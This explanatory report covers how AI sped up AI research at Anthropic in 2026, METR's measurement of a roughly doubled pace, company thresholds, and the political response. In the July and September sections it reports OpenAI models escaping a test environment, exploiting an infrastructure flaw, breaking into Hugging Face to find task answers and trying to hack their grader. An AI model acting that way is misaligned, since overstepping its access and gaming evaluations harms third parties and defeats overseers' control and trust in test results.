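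Measures of replaced labour are closer to work in a real company, where AI has to deal with unclear instructions and half-finished work, but somebody has to judge whether the AI could do the whole job. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff for its February 2026 risk report. METR criticised the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it needed other evidence to reach that conclusion.

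Jobs also change once AI writes most of the code. An entry-level researcher may then spend the day supervising agents, which makes it unclear what work the AI would have to replace. Full replacement would also come late, after AI had already sped up research.

The speed of progress is closest to the harm the companies fear, which is new abilities arriving faster than anyone can assess them. That harm doesn't depend on whether AI wrote the code, chose the experiments or replaced anybody. A developer can also use evidence that outsiders don't have. Google DeepMind plans to use its own progress at accelerating research to judge whether it has reached its thresholds, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into such research than it does.

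But a change in speed takes time to detect. Suppose a company's models normally gain 12 points a year on an index, and the pace suddenly doubles. After three months they have gained 6 points instead of 3, and one unusually good model could explain the difference. After a year they have gained 24 instead of 12, which is hard to dismiss, but by then the company has made an extra year's worth of progress.

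This problem is worse for OpenAI's lagging indicator. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months of progress, and six months would bring two and a half years. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the indicator is met. It adds that OpenAI doesn't define "several months" or a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that had no external evaluators.

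The post proposes a halt when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has passed two months. An outside judge would help with the last complaint, but two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times the length at which METR considers its current measurements unreliable. Evaluators would need to build much longer tasks before they could reliably measure a horizon that long.

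Anthropic reduces the delay by counting progress it "expects" as well as progress it has observed, so it could act on a forecast. Forecasts are easier to dispute, though, and the company still has to decide how much of the acceleration is due to AI rather than to more chips or staff. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible.

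## Have the thresholds been met? The evidence of 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the AI research threshold in its safety policy. In February, it had judged that its best model was below the threshold that applied then. Between those dates, the company's estimates of its own acceleration rose towards a factor of two, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the pace of progress had probably doubled.

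### The reports of February and August

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, in AI or any other field. Part of the evidence was the staff survey that METR criticised in May. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own later tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one.

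That reasoning works for a model that people have been using for three months, but it doesn't help a company judge a model before anyone uses it. METR therefore asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, which change early enough to give warning, and for a larger, more detailed survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case also relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

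The August report covered models up to 15 July. By then the main question had shifted from whether a model could replace a researcher to how much faster models were improving. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It was less definite in the private version, which METR also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

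Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. "Less than a factor of two" was a correct description of the estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

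In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

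Anthropic also had to consider the cause, since the threshold requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In the August report it was fairly confident that other factors had produced the speed-up of 2025, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in keeping the faster pace going. (The report drew some praise for its candour. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thanked the company for revealing a lot that it hadn't had to disclose, some of it "rather alarming".)

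Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the model's system card. That estimate doesn't rule out a doubling, but Anthropic had still not designated any of its models as past the threshold.

### "May imminently meet"

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus. In the first version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it amended the warning to admit that this had happened before. There it also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner found by comparing the filings.

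A company making such a statement has reason to list every risk it can think of, because investors can hardly complain later about a danger they were told of. The claim that AI is speeding up research may also attract buyers. But a false statement could bring legal trouble. The admission about the past is probably the more informative of the two changes, because it concerns something Anthropic had observed and reflects badly on its monitoring.

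### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Three days after the amendment, METR published the results of an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. A small team reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic had invited METR to investigate. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

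The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is well above 1, so progress on this measure has clearly accelerated. But the interval extends well below 2, so it is uncertain whether the pace has doubled.

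A one-time jump can also look like a lasting change of pace in a single year's figures. Suppose that models used to gain 12 points a year, then gained 23 in one year, or 1.9 times as much. The following year's gain would be 12 again if one unusually good model had added the extra 11 points and progress otherwise continued as before, but 23 if the pace itself had risen.

thezvi concedes that one could argue from the released models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models are the main evidence against this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's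 figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Three models in four months is still a small sample, and although METR's report plots their scores, outsiders can't test them.

The estimate changes a good deal with the data and the method:

| Estimated pace, compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, in the Opus 5.5 system card |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 system card |
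| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's index with newer unreleased models |
| 1.4 times | The benchmark estimate when other developers' models are included |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The benchmark estimate under different methods of analysis |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement |

The confidence interval covers chance variation and assumes that the method is sound. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and 1.1 is hardly any acceleration. The drop to 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Other developers may have sped up less than Anthropic, or adding models may have changed everyone's scores, because this kind of index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together.

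Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further doubts that METR raised about its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In the example, if the normal pace was 15 points a year instead of 12, then 23 points is only about 1.5 times as fast. METR also said its figure might turn out too low, because progress could speed up further as AI automates more research tasks.

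### What caused the acceleration

METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period, but the earlier rate of progress already reflected steady growth in compute. Compute could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying compute by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's index. Suppose the old pace was 12 points a year, with compute tripling annually. Gaining another 11 points from compute alone would take a further fivefold increase, so compute would have had to grow about sixteenfold in the year instead of threefold. METR had the figures for the company's training compute, and a change that large would have been hard to miss.

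With compute ruled out, the remaining explanations are better algorithms, better data and more staff, any of which could have come with or without AI's help. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, which fits Anthropic's account in its August report. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. For outsiders, the 80 per cent is therefore the weakest of METR's main figures, even though the meaning of the whole result depends on it.

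Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed. METR's own trial had also shown that developers can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

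A twelvefold uplift may not be compatible with the doubled pace of progress that METR measured. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with compute unchanged, it would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, roughly twice METR's figure. It fits better on Cotra's assumptions. She gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so twelve times the labour speeds up algorithmic progress by the square root of 12, or about 3.5 times. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace becomes (3.5 + 1) / 2, or about 2.2 times the old one. Whether the polls support the benchmark result or conflict with it depends on the formula, so they add little to the case.

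METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed

Most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions is missing from the published report, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. The missing material includes forecasts of how future models would perform, which became important a few days later.

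Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

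His second reason is serious, because a competitor could learn what to copy from a convincing explanation of why research sped up, but not from a dangerous model's test scores. The reason also suits the company commercially, and readers can't tell how much each reason weighed. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's analysis, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

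### Cotra's case that the threshold had been crossed

Without waiting for that report, Ajeya Cotra argued on 6 November, a day after METR published, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR had found that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so high, the two conditions in her summary of the policy. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

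The full policy makes this less certain, because the pace must also be double what Anthropic would now expect without AI's help. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, or 0.72. The pace without AI would then be 1.18, and the current pace is only 1.6 times that. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80 per cent, the current pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes that figure, but its central estimate is well below it.

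This is a very literal use of a rough percentage. Ideas get harder to find, so without AI, progress might by now have fallen below its old pace, which would make the second comparison easier to pass. The policy also lets Anthropic count acceleration it expects but hasn't yet observed. Cotra's conclusion was therefore reasonable, but METR's published figures didn't establish it.

She next worked out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Her estimate that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times the labour applies only to the beginning of an acceleration, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose, leaving compute aside, that hiring used to double a company's research labour every year, which was just enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the company starts going through ideas twice as fast, its labour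 must quadruple every year. Hiring still only doubles it, so the uplift from AI has to double every year to maintain the new pace.

Anthropic had been accelerating for some months, so Cotra raised her estimate to perhaps 10 times, while stressing that it could be much higher or lower. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers wouldn't have the same effect, because people in a large team get in one another's way. She notes that her figure is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. Their agreement is not strong evidence that either is right, since both numbers are very uncertain and the polls could easily be several times too high or too low.

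Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the researchers who build the next ones. What she calls the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. She called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and thought that, taken at face value, it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*.

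Such an extrapolation depends heavily on how much each year's worth of progress speeds up the next. At the doubled pace, a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes six months. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and the whole infinite series fits into twelve months. If each takes only a tenth less time than the one before, the second takes 5.4 months, and the company makes little more than two years' worth of progress in its first twelve months. We can't tell from METR's data which case is closer to the truth, because the data show that the pace rose but not how much each improvement contributes to the next. Cunningham and colleagues had tried to estimate that contribution and concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

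METR's report changed some other people's views less. thezvi, who quoted Cotra's conclusion in his commentary on the report, thought the pace was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but he had expected something like it and couldn't see why others hadn't. He accepted that the estimates might be wrong, that bottlenecks might yet appear, or that the results might matter less than people expected. He also recalled that Ryan Greenblatt, whom Cotra thanked for help with her modelling, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, that forecast was too low, even though Greenblatt was well informed and already worried about AI. Lorica considered METR's central finding significant, but cautioned that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

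### The statements of 9 and 10 November

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the system card, it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed a second amendment to its prospectus and announced in it that it had met the threshold. It said it based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

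Both statements can be true because they concern different tests in the policy. The first is whether a single model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and the company wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. The second concerns the pace of improvement from model to model, and for this test Anthropic may act on what it expects.

Suppose again that models used to gain 12 points a year. The model released in November is 21 points better than the one released a year earlier, 1.75 times the old pace. The company also has stronger models in training, and based on their early results it forecasts a gain of 26 points for the year ending next spring, about 2.2 times the old pace. The company can therefore truthfully write that the released model doesn't show a doubling and, a day later, that it expects one.

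Relying on forecasts lets Anthropic act before benchmark scores confirm a faster pace. The company had just admitted to investors that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it had happened.

But outsiders can't check the forecast because they haven't seen it. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen such forecasts but couldn't publish them. If progress in 2027 falls short of a doubling, it will also be hard to tell whether the determination was a mistake or a sensible precaution. METR's report makes the determination believable, because people outside the company had looked at much of the same data and found a pace close to the threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed.

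Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the event in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had written that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that further reports would follow.

### What Anthropic had to do next

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop. Under the July policy, it must delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards its own AI researcher, due by March 2028, so Anthropic would have trouble showing that no competitor was close. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

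The company plans in Anthropic's policy do follow, from logging critical AI development to systematically checking its models' behaviour. One of them was already largely in place. Anthropic had wanted its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a similar goal, limited to safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, as completed on 6 October. The company had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September.

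Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to deliver a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company argued that rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced further steps, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and transferred technical staff to safety and security in the meantime. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei described the pretraining delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

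The delay can't simply be a result of the determination, because Anthropic had already planned one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's October prospectus already mentioned a recent decision to delay the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". The article also objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Its author still believes that something was moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

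The 14-day wait targets the loop more directly, but its effect is probably small. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic finished a new internal model about every six weeks. If its researchers can't use each model for the first two weeks, they lose a third of the time in which it is the newest. But they can keep using the previous model, so if the new one would have made them 15 per cent more productive, the wait lowers their output by only about 5 per cent. Research on alignment, security and safety is also exempt, and the company decides what counts as such research. The wait does give people two weeks to study a model before it influences its successors, which may be more valuable than the slowdown.

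### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it can't settle where other developers stand on their own scales. The definitions differ so much that the same evidence would count as a different level at each company:

| Scale | Level | Would a doubled pace, with people still in charge, meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Almost certainly, if AI caused the doubling |
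| OpenAI | Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | No |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: substantially faster than historical rates | Probably, though "substantially" has no number |
| Google DeepMind | Automation: full replacement of any team that improves AI | No |

OpenAI is still working towards an automated AI researcher, so it doesn't claim to have the superhuman research scientist that would count as Critical. The research intern it announced in September is much closer to the High level. But an intern that handles well-defined tasks lasting a few days might not be as useful as a mid-career engineer, who also notices when the task is wrong.

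AI writes three quarters of Google's new code, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent in 2025. These are Google's best-known figures, but neither measures how quickly one Gemini model improves on the last, which the acceleration level depends on. To apply its own definition, Google DeepMind would need a comparison like the one METR made at Anthropic, with unreleased models included.

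## How the milestone was received

AI had been writing code in programmers' editors for five years by the time Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold. For most of those years, companies and journalists treated AI-written code as news about products, profits and jobs. People argued about it a lot, but hardly anyone called for exceptional action.

### Products, earnings and jobs

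GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer", a helper for a person who stays in charge. The first big dispute was about copyright, when programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 over their use of public code. Researchers who studied the tools mostly asked how much time they saved. In March 2023, Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4. His complaint that companies had taught AI to code came out a month later and is much less well known.

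Figures on AI's share of the code usually reached the public as business news. Pichai gave investors Google's figure of a quarter. Amodei made his 90 per cent forecast when asked about jobs, and later coverage was mostly about whether it had come true. People who followed this news would have learned that programming was getting cheaper and that programmers might lose work, but heard much less about whether the tools could help build their own successors.

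In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025) explains in *Past the event horizon?* that Altman meant researchers who use AI to develop better AI. Altman conceded that this was different from an AI that updates its own code autonomously, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". His evidence was that scientists were telling OpenAI they had become two or three times as productive.

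Some people on social media wondered what Altman had seen inside OpenAI, and others accused him of shameless hype. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought Altman might be right and cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example.

Altman, the head of a leading developer, had announced the start of the process that Good and Yudkowsky wrote about, and it was one story among several that week. The sceptics had good grounds, since METR's trial that year showed how badly developers can misjudge AI's effect on their productivity. Altman's tone was also calming. He told readers that the approach to superintelligence was turning out less weird than one might expect.

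### The June essay and its critics

Anthropic's staff sounded more worried a year later. In May 2026, Axios reported that the company's co-founder Jack Clark saw a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. On 4 June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, which included the figures on merged code and the eightfold rise in output per engineer. Clark told Axios, for its article *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that the company wanted to give people a sense of what was coming and to reach lawmakers early.

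In the essay, Anthropic also proposed that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the company pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics.

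According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" then "erupted on social media". Much of the response was hostile. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the essay a bait and switch "to some degree". He wrote in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that the company was trying to frighten people about a loss of control when it had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control".

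Part of the disagreement between Marcus and Anthropic was over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". Marcus used the term for AI that serves people as a coding tool, which he said we already had, while Anthropic used it for AI that develops its successor autonomously, which it said we didn't have yet. Both accepted that people still set the direction, and Marcus thought the company's argument for slowing down deserved consideration. They did disagree about what faster coding implies for the next few years. Marcus thought artificial general intelligence would take new ideas, which faster coding wouldn't supply.

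Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the evidence showed AI to be helpful but did not amount to a great leap. Tom's Hardware objected more precisely that Anthropic hadn't separated AI's contribution to the improvement from the effects of more compute, more data and research led by people. This was the strongest criticism of the essay, and METR tried to make that separation as part of its later investigation.

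Other critics questioned the company's motives. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days earlier, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. Nolan adds that in February it had dropped a pledge similar to the pause it now recommended. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said the company warned of disaster and then raced ahead anyway: "you want the government to save us from... you". Giansiracusa didn't believe the call to slow down was genuine. The timing is a fair reason to want better evidence, but it can't show that the essay was wrong, since a true claim about fast progress would have helped the share sale just as much as a false one.

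Not everyone was dismissive. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, considered a coordinated slowdown less far-fetched than it would have seemed a short time before. The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed what he called an easy way to slow self-improvement. The company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research and would give everyone else access to it. Howard argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing, though a rival could use the best model to build a better one. He didn't want a slowdown but was objecting that Anthropic kept its top model for its own research while limiting what others could do with it, and so gained power over them.

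Amodei also cited AI-written code that June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in four years models had gone from writing barely coherent lines to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He used this as a measure of speed, to show how far AI was outrunning political institutions, rather than as a danger in itself.

### The July letter

In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and Clark signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior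 researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. The number of signatures soon passed 1,200.

The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but didn't say that anyone should use it yet. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this allowed so many people to sign, because they didn't have to agree on how bad the risks were or whether it was time to act. He called it the most important open letter in years and took it as proof of how frightened many employees were.

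The letter treats competition as the main obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two rivals might both prefer a slower race, but each gains by speeding up if the other slows down, and falls behind if it slows down alone, so both speed up.

The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped from a test environment and, without being asked to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own infrastructure,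 used it to reach a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the tasks.

The letter mentions neither this attack nor AI-written code. Its organisers had probably started before OpenAI's disclosure, because collecting more than a thousand signatures at competing companies within a week would have been remarkably quick. But the attack shaped how people received the letter. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman said the escape was raising long-term questions, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around its new abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter's aim.

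The US government had already intervened that summer because of what particular models could do, not because of how much code AI was writing at the companies that made them. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. Officials then found that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers.

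### September: "We must slow the pace"

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents pursued targets nobody had set them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

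He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models could misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

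His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. (Its article also describes the attack on Hugging Face as a joint project between the two companies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* calls it an experiment, so part of the public probably never learned that one company's agents had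 broken into another.)

Singh reports that two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, had recently resigned, warning of a race to build machines smarter than people. That September, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneers who don't work for any of the big developers, wrote a paper on the subject with Pachocki, Clark and others. After that it was harder to dismiss the concern as marketing by one company.

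Several members of Congress thought Amodei had asked for too little, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna wanted to pause recursively self-improving AI and make companies liable, with criminal penalties. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. Senator Chris Van Hollen said OpenAI should withdraw its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, from public use if it couldn't guarantee the model's safety.

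President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed slowing down. Developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down, so Huang is open to the suspicion of self-interest at least as much as Amodei is. ETV Bharat reports that Trump's administration encouraged the companies to police themselves.

### After METR's findings

METR concluded in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which was the first detailed outside evidence on the question. The finding reached a general audience through the US radio programme Marketplace, which interviewed Rachel Steratore of RAND, who said that now was the time to prepare. But there was no rush to act like the one after the Hugging Face attack. Investors read Anthropic's statement that it had met its own threshold and soon afterwards bought its shares in what The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO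 Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* calls a record-breaking debut.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", a more negative view than the one in Anthropic's June essay. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

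His speed limit would be a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself, at least at first. Anthropic has recently produced a new model every six weeks. At that pace, a 60-day wait would mean its researchers could never use the newest model for this work, because the next one would arrive before the wait ended.

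Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that slowing to 85 would have been a closer comparison. He supposes that a runaway takes six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Even these totals overstate the delay, because research can continue with older models during each wait.

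Zvi welcomed much of the legislative outline but doubted that it would force companies to comply. He thought that a determined developer could easily game a risk report, and that to protect their intellectual property, companies were not giving embedded evaluators the full access they had promised. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, because if Amodei would not, fear of authoritarian states could not be his main objection to a pause.

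Others considered any form of pacing too weak. Representative Greg Casar said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### What set off the alarm

The people who called for action in 2026 gave different reasons:

| Date | Who | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
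| June | Favaro and Clark | AI does a growing share of AI development, including most of Anthropic's code |
| July | Signatories of the letter | Companies may be close to automating AI research |
| July | Altman | Models that escaped from a test, and society's need to adapt to new abilities |
| September | Amodei | Faster progress driven by AI, and the Hugging Face attack |
| September | Khanna | Self-improving AI that people could lose control of |
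| September | Van Hollen | Models that broke containment |
| November | Amodei | Self-improvement that could accelerate out of control |

AI-written code features prominently only in June. Favaro and Clark used it as evidence of a trend, and they worried about where that trend might lead.

Published measurements of acceleration can't explain the alarm either, because METR's came out after most of it. People inside the companies had such evidence earlier. Anthropic had already acknowledged a considerable speed-up in its August risk report, and its staff could see unreleased models. Employees therefore seem to have reacted to an acceleration they observed or expected, months before outsiders could check it.

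The alarm predated the attack on Hugging Face, since the June essay came first, but the attack probably did a lot to spread it. Critics accused Anthropic of hype when it warned about self-improvement in June, whereas two of Amodei's main rivals agreed with his warning in September. The attack doesn't fully explain that difference, because the July letter had appeared and the models themselves had changed by then. But Amodei named the attack as one of the two things that changed his mind, and politicians could respond to it without understanding a growth model. Van Hollen's demand concerned a specific product the public was using.

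### Why the code caused so little

One explanation for the earlier calm is that the change came in small steps. AI's share of Google's new code rose from a quarter to three quarters over eighteen months, or less than three percentage points a month. The reaction in June 2026 offers some support for this, since Anthropic had published several years of internal figures at once, and the gradual change became a steep curve on a chart. But the essay also raised the prospect of a pause, so the chart may not explain the reaction. The steps were also larger at Anthropic, where Claude's share of the code grew by about five points a month after the release of Claude Code.

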